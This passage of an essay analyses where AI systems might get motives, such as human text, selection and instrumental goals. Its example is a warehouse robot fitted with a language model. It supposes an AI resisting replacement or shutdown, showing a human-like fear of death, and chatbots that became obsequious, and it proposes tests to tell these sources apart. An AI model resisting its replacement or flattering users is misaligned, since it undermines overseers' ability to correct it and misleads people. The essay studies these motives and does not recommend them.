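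| Human text | Training to predict what people write | Survival and power, as people describe them | Many, including fear, jealousy and affection |

Human text is the only one of these sources that readily supplies particular human drives. A machine that protects itself so it can keep shelving parcels has no reason to fear spiders or miss its friends. Selection could in principle produce almost any motive, but people select for traits that are convenient to them. Boudry mentions that developers have selected chatbots for friendliness and obedience, to the point that ChatGPT became obsequious.

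A language model learns what people want and fear from human text, without acquiring the bodily processes behind those drives. It can write like a hungry person, but unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agents, it has no energy level that falls over time and rises with eating. It could therefore show a recognisably human fear of death without any equivalent of satiety.

Engineers could partly distinguish these sources by changing the situation. If a machine resists being replaced even by a successor that would do its job equally well, it isn't protecting itself merely to get the job done. If it stops resisting when engineers remove the dramatic details from the prompt, the resistance probably came from stories.

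The warehouse company might need such tests even if the cortex it copied has no drives. Its staff will want to talk to the robot, and the easiest way to let them is to add a language model. If that model also helps choose the robot's actions, the robot could acquire human motives from the text the model learned from, even though the company copied no source of animal motivation from the brain.
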